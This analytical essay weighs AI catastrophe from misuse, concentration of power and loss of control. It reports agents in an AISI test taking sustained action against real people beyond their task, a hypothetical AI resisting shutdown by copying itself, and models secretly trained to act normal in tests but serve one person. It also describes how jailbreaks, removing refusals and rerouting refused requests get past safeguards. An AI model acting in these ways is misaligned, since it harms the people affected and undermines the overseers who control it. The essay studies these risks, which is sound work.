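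Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that these aims can conflict, because a truthful and helpful answer to a poisoner is harmful. Many jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, exploit this conflict. A small amount of further training can also remove a model's refusals, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore compare to a "shallow behavioral gloss".

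Safeguards improved in 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the later model's biological safeguards. But AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

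Protection still differed greatly between companies in mid-2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. The true cost may be much higher, but a state or a rich criminal group could easily spend more than that.

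Attackers also don't have to defeat the best-protected model. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the user had reached Claude through a platform that passed rejected requests to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator returned under new identities. A strong safeguard on one model therefore prevents only the harm that less protected models could not have caused.

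Filtering also requires guessing what people want the information for. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the users were working scientists, and the company could not "assert that they intended harm". The same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine. Better alignment does not remove this difficulty, because even a system that interprets a request perfectly lacks information about who is asking. Refusing every doubtful request would obstruct medicine, while trusting everyone would sometimes help an attacker.

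These safeguards offer little protection when a developer publishes a model as open weights. Anyone can run it on their own computers, where no company can filter requests or ban users. Bengio told the US Senate forum in 2023 that removing the protections from Meta's open model Llama 2 had taken little effort and a few hundred dollars. Open models also follow closely behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So refusals by the leading closed models seem to delay public access to a cyber capability by around half a year.

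### How much AI adds to biological misuse

A failed safeguard matters only as much as the model adds to what a malicious person could already do, an addition researchers call uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group of 77 had the internet and leading chatbots with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

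This difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbot users also tended to get further through the steps. A very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The trial did not test whether novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

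AI helped much more in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices written and programming problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

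The usual explanation for the gap between these two studies is tacit knowledge, or skill that people gain only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation against the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. They looked at one task that began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 chatbot users who reached this step chose the right materials. But many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 continued with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

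On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded in the practical work. On the new count, up to 12 of 29 (41%) did. Some failures that looked like poor lab technique were therefore planning errors, and the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift, though better advice doesn't necessarily help someone succeed in the lab.

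Scientists disagree about how much protection attackers' lack of laboratory experience still provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots currently have a fairly limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's September 2026 summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks models built specifically for biology may change that. The two positions are compatible if inexperience still stops most people but will stop fewer of them as models improve.

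Developers have used similar evidence to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that an Anthropic trial in 2024 found no sign that Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then activated AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

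Anthropic's reason was that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. A company can cross this precautionary threshold because its model is dangerous or because its tests are too weak to show that the model is safe. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants. The 2026 misuse cases involved trained scientists, whom the trials with novices did not study. Anthropic told CBS News that these cases showed what its models could do but not that anyone would use this to make a weapon.

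### Cyber capabilities

The cyber evidence is stronger, partly because researchers can build a realistic computer network much more easily than they can imitate a biological attack. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

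AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. It had also disabled one of the usual protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But models are improving quickly. AISI had reported in May that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

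AISI gave the models a goal and they did the rest themselves, so the test did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. The result bears as much on what an uncontrolled system could do as on misuse. Anthropic has gone further on human attackers, saying that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored attackers and individuals, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. This is one company's judgement based on the cases it has caught. The low cost of AISI's runs supports it, though the same reservations about the test apply.

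### When the operator is malicious

Refusing hostile users does not protect against a malicious operator, who can remove the refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a more obedient system is more dangerous in such an operator's hands, and they illustrate this with existing techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer, whoever those people are. In constitutional AI, a variant developed at Anthropic, a model gives the ratings. Its developers acknowledged that this lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, including "pernicious systems".

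The danger that an obedient AI system adds depends on how long it stays obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system's goals match its operator's current goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the system keeps following the operator as those goals change. A statically aligned system may become misaligned over time. A dynamically aligned system avoids this, but it also lets an operator carry out a long, complicated plan or turn a system with a harmless purpose to a harmful one. Safety researchers often want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals from outside, but a person planning to seize power would want this too.

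One response is to align AI with everyone's interests, so that no group is left out for the system to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the purely conceptual argument that alignment must enable misuse. But they doubt that it solves the practical problem, since anyone who controls the model can use the same alignment techniques to replace its goals. Another response is to build a system that deliberately resists misuse. A superhuman system with that goal would probably succeed, but it could also resist people trying to correct a real fault.

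These conflicts do not affect every kind of research equally. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. It can make jailbreaks less effective without making the system more obedient to its owner, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct route from robustness research to catastrophic misuse. Someone who cares about both dangers should therefore favour it more than someone who cares only about making AI follow instructions. But if the developers chose the original behaviour badly, a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect.

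### When one person ignores the safe method

Even if researchers discover how to build a very capable AI that never tries to escape control, someone could still decide not to use the method. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio wrote that he was "quite confident" people could build useful and safe superhuman question-answering systems if they gave up AI agency, so that the systems had no goals of their own and took no actions. But he saw no conceptual difficulty in adding a program that asks such a system how to achieve a goal and then acts on the answers, as Auto-GPT had already done with ChatGPT. He concluded that a safe recipe is not enough without a political and social environment in which people follow it.

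The clearest example of deliberate release is the case Bengio described to the Senate forum, in which a person instructs a powerful AI to make self-preservation its main goal. The system could become dangerous without any flaw in its training, as long as it accepts the instruction and is capable enough to act on it, perhaps by copying itself to many computers so that nobody can switch it off. The person who gave the instruction may then lose control too, and may have wanted to. An experiment called ChaosGPT had told an AI agent to destroy humanity. Bengio considered it a joke because the AI was nowhere near competent enough, but it showed that somebody would give an AI such an instruction.

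Bengio did not think malice was necessary. Militaries might give a system a goal such as victory that takes priority over avoiding harm, and people with good intentions also take serious risks. He cited the 1945 Trinity test, when scientists exploded the first atomic bomb despite some uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. A more recent example comes from AISI, which works to make AI safer. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test to match the tools a human attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people beyond the task, so a test meant to measure misuse led to a small loss of control. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

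The number of people with access to dangerous AI therefore affects the technical problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups can build a dangerous system and each has a 1% chance of ignoring the safe method. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one group ignores it is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With ten groups, it is about 10%. The groups' decisions would not be independent, since all of them could face the same laws and competitive pressure. But the calculation shows why a safety method that most developers adopt may still fail to prevent a catastrophe. It also gives researchers a reason to make safe methods cheap, so that each group has less reason to avoid them.

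### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Society could survive some hostile or uncontrolled AI systems if aligned AI can protect people from them. Bengio told the Senate forum that regulation was unlikely to prevent every dangerous AI, so people might need "aligned, defensive AIs". In his FAQ he wrote that AI could help with cybersecurity, tracking fraud and detecting pathogens, but he did not trust such a defence to be a "silver bullet". Defenders would also need some success at alignment first, because they could not rely on a system that might turn against them.

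The argument that attackers gain more than defenders starts from Hinton's point that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bengio adds that society developed its protections against human criminals, and that cyber defences are built to stop one carefully written malicious program rather than many different programs launched together. Cheap AI labour makes such an attack more practical. But Zero Energy does not settle whether attackers gain more, because AISI tested them against a network that nobody was actively defending.

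Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, took a more hopeful view of the same result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said that the tools needed to resist AI-powered attacks already exist and only the urgency is new. He added that AISI's result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. A company could use the same kind of AI to search its own network before an attacker does. But Haigh wants organisations to find and fix weaknesses "within hours, not days", and to disconnect old systems they cannot maintain. Many organisations will not manage this soon, so attackers will probably benefit first, even if careful defenders eventually benefit more.

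Defence is harder in biology than in software because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it reaches anyone. Biological defence therefore relies more on stopping an attack early. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the research organisation RAND considers no single safeguard sufficient and recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of the materials people order, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the new defences use AI. For example, Radical Numerics, a start-up listed by Homeland Security News Wire, says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

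The dispute also depends on how quickly AI improves. LeCun's optimism about defences assumes gradual progress, and Bengio agrees that society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow. He worries most that one developer might find an improvement that makes its system far more capable than any other. Nobody else would then have a comparable system for defence, so any advantage that defence has between equally capable systems would not apply. We cannot tell from evidence about today's attacks whether such a jump will happen.

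### Whether ranking misuse first implies that alignment is easy

Catastrophic misuse of AI seems to require a system that does what a malicious person wants. Someone who worries most about misuse might therefore appear to think that developers will succeed in making AI obedient, and so that alignment is easy.

The inference holds for people who expect AI to remain a tool, since a system without goals of its own would not try to escape. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise argue that a less agentic AGI poses a lower risk of misalignment but a higher risk of misuse, because it could not decide to resist a malicious user. Researchers who rank misuse first for this reason do think misaligned machines pose little danger, but they avoid the hard part of alignment by assuming that nobody will build capable agents. Companies already sell agents, and the incidents of 2026 show that agents can act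 in ways their operators did not intend.

Someone who ranks misuse first may still think alignment is hard. The ranking may be based on which danger will come sooner, as Hinton's was in December 2025. A person could expect criminals to carry out a serious attack with today's imperfect models within two years, and systems that nobody knows how to align to take over within ten. The same can happen when the ranking is based on probability. In Bengio's formula, someone who is very pessimistic about alignment could still rank misuse first, by giving a 90% chance that a person will instruct a superhuman AI to do something catastrophic and an 80% chance that a person will make one dangerously misaligned.

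Some misuse also needs much less than full alignment. A person who deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI does not need it to keep obeying, but does need others to be unable to regain control. Someone who fears this kind of misuse most may therefore think that advanced AI is extremely difficult to control. Similarly, someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed may still rank loss of control first, because they consider a small chance of extinction worse than a large chance of a lesser disaster.

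To learn what people think about alignment, it is better to ask which dangers would remain if everyone who built and used AI meant well. People who see AI as a tool would mention accidents and social disruption. Hinton and Bengio would still mention loss of control, so their concern about misuse isn't evidence that either thinks alignment is easy. Likewise, respondents to the AI Impacts survey of the wider field were more concerned about engineered viruses than badly set goals, yet most considered alignment harder than other problems in AI.

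## How concern about concentrated power and military use changes the goal

A researcher who worries only about loss of control can regard the problem as solved once AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. Someone who also worries about concentrated power still has to ask who those operators are, what they want, and who could stop them. As Bengio told the Senate forum in 2023, "Raw intellectual capabilities can be directed toward any goal, good or bad." He therefore wants AI that people can control and that no small group controls alone. These aims sometimes conflict, because the simplest way to keep a dangerous system under control is to let very few people use it.

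### How obedient AI could help a small group seize power

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to run the ministries, and technicians to keep the electricity and broadcasts on, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation.

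They argue that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, a ruler no longer needs those people's consent. A soldier has reasons to disobey an order to fire on a crowd, such as her oath, the chance that her brother is in the crowd, and the risk of being tried in court afterwards. An AI system has such reasons only if it was trained to have them.

Developers could instead make an AI loyal to one person, either openly or secretly. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey the chain of command, which he heads, and this would look like ordinary discipline until he gave an unlawful order. An executive, or a spy inside the company, might secretly train a model to behave normally in every test but serve one person's interests at a decisive moment. If that model later helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Progress in alignment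 helps the plotter here too.

The plotters also need exclusive access to the strongest AI, because loyal AI would not be enough if everyone else had AI just as good. Companies often use their newest models internally before selling them. If AI speeds up AI research, the models inside one company could become far stronger than any outside it. A few executives or officials could then set a great many copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design, and their rivals would not know what they faced.

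How soon this could happen depends partly on which people AI can replace first. Armies still consist mainly of humans, and replacing them would take very large numbers of robots and drones, while reading citizens' messages and running a ministry take none. AI may therefore first help an elected leader weaken courts and elections from within, which takes fewer soldiers than an armed coup. It is also uncertain whether one group would have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Open models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by only months, and so short a lead might not let anyone overpower a state. The danger grows if automated research lets one developer pull away from the rest, the kind of jump that worries Bengio.

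Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties, and to share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. The refusals are awkward for alignment researchers because a model that may refuse its commander has to judge whether an order is legitimate, and it may judge wrongly. Barak was willing to do without an AI Petrov, but someone who fears coups most would want any system that controls weapons to have at least some of Petrov's independence.

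Preventing AI-enabled coups also matters to people who fear only an AI takeover. The plotter of such a coup has to give AI systems command of weapons and infrastructure, and dismiss the people who would notice if the systems stopped obeying. If the plotter was wrong to expect obedience, the coup will have given the systems most of what they need to take over.

### Losing influence without a coup

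*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that involves no plot. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit mechanisms, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need them. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a company has to treat workers well enough that they stay. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need weakens. Elections may continue, but a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies loses little by ignoring the result, and a strike doesn't disrupt anything if nobody needs the strikers' work.

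Losses in one area can then worsen those in another. Automated companies that grow rich can pay for more of the news and entertainment people see, which affects how people vote on rules for those companies. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people might align AGIs to particular people or groups and still end up with a civilisation that nobody wants. He thought such a civilisation would probably look like "growth for growth's sake".

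An AI-enabled coup has a beneficiary who gives the orders, so investigators can look for a conspirator. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each system may obey its owner perfectly, but the owners eventually lose influence too, because competitors overtake any owner who insists on human judgement. Aligning each system more closely with its owner would not prevent this. The scenario resembles passive loss of control, which Bengio described to the Senate forum as "gradually handing it over", but it extends the idea from organisations to whole societies.

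There is no direct evidence for the gradual scenario, since no society has yet stopped needing most of its people. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Some of their governments tax citizens lightly and give them little say. But Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and kept it afterwards. This suggests that democratic institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens for money, at least where the citizens still work and fight for the country.

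*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful because voters who see their jobs disappear may elect a government that restricts AI, or mass unemployment may cause a slump that dries up investment. Unrest could also help a strongman take power, and he might then use AI police to keep it. The objection makes a smooth, unnoticed loss of influence less plausible, but a disrupted one could still leave most people without power.

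### Weapons and races between states

A large automated arsenal increases the damage that a dictator, an invader or an escaped AI could do. The robot soldiers that Hinton warned about in 2023 would replace human soldiers who might refuse to fire on their own people, so a government could use weapons bought for foreign wars against its own citizens. In his *Journal of Democracy* essay that year, Bengio wrote that governments could strengthen their hold on power with cameras, monitoring of online discussion, AI-driven policing and military weapons. He also told the Senate forum that an AI system trying to avoid shutdown might insert security vulnerabilities to gain control of autonomous weapons.

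In December 2025 Bengio argued that societies will flourish alongside transformative AI only if they manage it as a global public good, and in September 2026 he was still warning that states might use it for military domination. But a state that gives up autonomous weapons on its own gains little. A small country facing a larger army may have no other way to match it, and a commander who can send a machine instead of a young soldier has a good reason to do so. Hinton and Bengio worry about what happens when every state reasons this way. Bengio therefore emphasizes international agreements, which could make restraint less of a disadvantage for each state.

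### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether a company could keep its AI out of such uses. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. The label keeps government bodies, and companies that do business with them, from using Anthropic's products on government projects.

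Anthropic sued twice. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that the department was free to choose its suppliers but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. A government that feared sabotage would probably not have done that. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label in the other case, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

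The two courts applied different laws. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from a conservative outlet, explains that the law in Lin's case focuses on adversaries with malicious aims. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a technology, so the department did not have to show malice. According to the court record, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The majority accepted that commanders could reasonably worry that Claude would fail to perform a lawful task when needed. The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate". Both rulings stood at the end of September.

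The case bears on concentrated power because each use Anthropic refused would replace people who might themselves refuse, whether analysts who watch citizens or soldiers who fire on them. Anthropic's stated reasons were narrower. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, it argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that AI surveillance threatens civil life. The reliability argument would weaken as models improve, while the argument from concentrated power would grow stronger, because a reliable weapon is more useful to someone planning a coup.

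The appeals court's decision also shows how hard it would be to protect against coups by building AI that can refuse orders, because the department regarded that ability as a risk. Its concern is reasonable in battle and does not show that anyone planned to misuse Claude. But a rule that permits every lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and a leader who controls the legislature can change the law.

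Anthropic's position also raises a problem, because a company that could veto the military decisions of an elected government would itself hold concentrated power. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Lin's ruling but wanted Congress to set limits on surveillance, rather than leaving them to "closed-door contract negotiations between a few powerful people". The department's freedom to change suppliers strengthens his argument, since one company's refusal protects the public only until a competitor agrees.

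### Remedies that pull against each other

The conflict is clearest in the choice between publishing and withholding a model's weights. Bengio opposed publishing the weights of very advanced models both because terrorists could use them and because no government could track all the copies or what people did with them. He wanted a regulator rather than a company's chief executive to decide whether to release a powerful model. But he also warned that licences and limits on open release could leave the most dangerous systems with a few laboratories, whose controllers "may wield dangerously excessive power".

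Publishing a model's weights disperses power less than it might seem to, because people need chips to run the model. A company with a hundred thousand processors can run far more copies than a student with one, even though both can download the same weights. Publication does let outsiders search a model for hidden loyalties, and lets users keep the model if its developer or a government cuts them off. Even models too weak to cause a catastrophe offer these benefits, while the danger grows with capability. Someone can therefore consistently support publishing most of today's models and oppose publishing much stronger ones, but has to decide where to draw the line.

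A single national project would stop companies in one country from racing each other, place AI development under one set of safety rules, and be easier to guard than ten separate sites. But it would give anyone who captured the government control over the country's best AI. Bengio warned that if one democracy held the most advanced systems and a political shock crippled its democratic institutions, "humanity as a whole could be in danger". Hegseth's proposal to compel Anthropic to provide its technology suggests that officials might want such control even without a national project.

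If an authoritarian government would use superhuman AI to dominate its neighbours, democracies have a reason to build it first. A secure lead could even help with safety, because the leading country would have time to slow down and test. But its rival can't be sure the leader will slow down, and so has a reason to speed up. Both sides may then cut testing short and keep their work secret from their own courts and voters as well as from each other. Racing therefore reduces the risk of rule from abroad, if the democracies win, but increases the risks of losing control of AI and of a seizure of power at home.

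| Remedy | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Concentration of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights closed | Harder | More likely | Less likely |
| Publishing weights | Easier | Less likely, but chips still matter | More likely |
| One national project | Harder, if security holds | More likely, with one place to capture | Easier to coordinate safety, but no comparable system for defence |
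| Racing a hostile state | Little direct effect | Less likely from abroad, more likely at home | More likely |

Some measures against loss of control do less to concentrate power. Bengio asked governments to require an off-switch that a regulator could trigger if a system proved unsafe. The regulator could stop the system but not use it, so a corrupt official could harm a company but could not take over a country. Bengio also wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe, as drug companies must do for a new medicine. This would slow the leading companies, although the cost of proving safety might keep smaller ones out.

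### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio proposed resolving these conflicts by building several laboratories in different democracies, an idea he sets out most fully in his *Journal of Democracy* essay. The laboratories would be independent non-profits, funded mostly by governments, and their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, including those that people direct. The rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and part of the funding. Links to a body such as the United Nations would help keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries.

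The laboratories would share their discoveries with each other but keep defensive methods and advances in capability secret from everyone else, since a rogue AI with internet access could read anything they published. They would pass safe applications, such as those in medicine, to universities and companies. Bengio told the Senate forum that each laboratory might have a board with independent academics, civil society groups and representatives of other countries.

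He rejected for-profit laboratories because investors would want market dominance, and a company seeking it would not share important discoveries. It would also have a commercial reason to build systems that act autonomously, even though systems that cannot do so are safer. He also worried about direct government control, since governments might use the technology against other countries or political opponents at home. He hoped that democracies would rule out such uses by negotiating the funding together.

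The plan has the same advantages as closed weights against misuse by criminals and terrorists, and it adds a research programme devoted to defence. Its weakness is security, because several laboratories would share their discoveries and a thief could steal them all from the least careful one. An insider who disagrees with the secrecy could also leak the AI.

The plan guards against concentrated power by keeping its members roughly equal, so that if one country became a dictatorship, the others would still have comparable AI. This depends on every laboratory continuing to share, even after a discovery that would put it far ahead, and on governments respecting the independence of laboratories on their own territory, which they could probably seize in a crisis. Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect, so the board would need people who understand the technology well enough to challenge the scientists.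 A country outside the group might see the network as a bloc of democracies trying to dominate it, whatever its rules.

The rules are particularly weak on military use. They would forbid laboratories to use AI for military dominance, but Bengio also expected the laboratories to work closely with member countries' national security agencies. A system that can stop a rogue AI from hacking a power grid would probably also be useful for hacking one. A government could call almost any such research defensive, so the umbrella organisation would have to judge each project instead of relying on the general rule.

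Bengio argued that having several laboratories helps protect against loss of control, because a rogue AI from one would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. This defence works only if those other AIs are sound. Laboratories that share their methods may also share their mistakes, so their systems might fail together. Bengio's own explanation of the 2026 incidents increases this concern, because he blames ordinary training methods that all the laboratories might use. He did want the laboratories to pursue diverse approaches independently. By this reasoning, the defence depends on that diversity, and at least one laboratory should work on systems that do not act as agents at all.

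The network would also need to keep up with the most capable private systems, which is difficult under Bengio's condition that nobody should start an AI race before the control problem is better understood. LawZero, his non-profit, is a research group, not a network of publicly funded frontier laboratories. The proposal is therefore best understood as a set of requirements for a solution. It deals with each danger better than a single national project does, as long as the members keep trusting one another.

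### Whether a human takeover would be better or worse than an AI takeover

When remedies conflict, the choice partly depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that merging a country's AI companies into one guarded project would lower the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points and raise the chance of a human takeover by five. The merger would then do more good than harm only if a human takeover were less than two-fifths as bad as an AI takeover.

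In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labelled a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argued that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and that ordinary life still rewards some of it. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can watch their behaviour, and even their thinking, far more closely than a parent can watch a child. He thought the models of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

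Davidson argued that comparing the average person with the average model is a mistake, because neither seizes power. An AI that takes over has escaped the control its developers intended, so its other values are probably worse than expected too. Those values could be very bad, because people know much less about the range of possible AI values than about the range of human ones. But he thought that seizing power mainly shows that an AI lacks respect for rules and other people's authority. It may still care about human welfare, if training in good values worked better than training in obedience. He also expected AI systems to form concepts much like human ones and therefore to want things that people recognise.

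A human who seizes a country for a small group is probably more narcissistic, more ruthless and less empathetic than most people. Humans also sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson thought less likely in an AI. But a ruler with total security and material abundance would have less reason to mistreat anyone, and could become kinder after winning. Davidson also thought a human ruler was more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, although one who listened to AI advice might avoid them.

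In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected that neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from what their trainers wanted, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction. Almost no competent person, the commenter added, wants everybody dead. Another commenter replied that this is weak evidence about what a person would do after a takeover, because no human has ever held that much power. Hitler needed his followers' cooperation, this commenter argued, but a ruler who could replace anyone with an AI would not need it and might kill most of humanity.

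They disagreed partly about what rulers want from other people. The first commenter thought that a tyrant would keep some people alive, because most human desires beyond physical needs involve other humans, whether a person wants love or wants everyone to cower in fear. The second thought that AI companions could satisfy such desires at least as well as people. The first also valued survival itself very highly, because a surviving population has some chance of a better future. That argument is strong, but it is weaker if the ruler has an obedient AI that could preserve his regime after his death. Someone who gives most weight to extreme suffering may instead consider tyranny worse than extinction, and one reader said that extinction by AI could be preferable to rule by some humans.

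The comparison also depends on how hard alignment is. One commenter thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to imitating human text and adding a little training in good behaviour, but wrong if they relied heavily on rewarding results. Davidson had raised the same concern. He expected future systems to spend much of their training on automated tasks, and thought that drives such as finishing on time or using resources efficiently could lead an AI to build a future of little value to people. Developers have since used more reward-based training, which Bengio partly blames for the 2026 incidents. The case for preferring an AI takeover has therefore probably weakened since January 2025, though the incidents do not show what such agents would do if they controlled a whole country. Some readers had already found Davidson's arguments more favourable to human takeover than he did.

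One kind of takeover can also follow the other. A ruler who controls all of a country's AI has no domestic competitors and so could be more careful, which would lower the risk of losing control later. But the risk could instead rise if, as Bengio believes, authoritarian rulers make worse decisions about powerful AI, and nobody could force such a ruler to admit that his systems were unsafe. Anyone who calls a human takeover the lesser evil is therefore relying on the ruler's willingness to hear bad news. Safety leaders who wanted more work on human takeover in 2026 did not have to decide which kind was worse, because some precautions, such as keeping people who can refuse orders in the chain of command, would make both harder.

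## How the weighting changes an estimate of difficulty

Two people can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is and still disagree about what would prevent it, because one expects uncontrolled machines to cause it and the other expects people to. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let u be the probability that capable AI escapes human control, with catastrophic results. Let h be the probability that people cause a catastrophe with AI, given that it stays under control. A terrorist's engineered virus and a permanent dictatorship would both count towards h. The total risk is then:

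R = u + (1 − u) × h

The term (1 − u) × h is the probability that AI stays under control and people use it to cause a catastrophe. Bengio's 2023 formula assumed that misuse and misalignment are independent. The formula here does not need that assumption, because h covers only the cases in which control holds.

### Two people with the same total

Suppose that Ada fears mostly uncontrolled machines and Ben fears mostly people. Both are invented, and so are their numbers.

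| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI escapes control (u) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance that people cause catastrophe with controlled AI (h) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total risk (R) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total if u halves | 0.145 | 0.22 |
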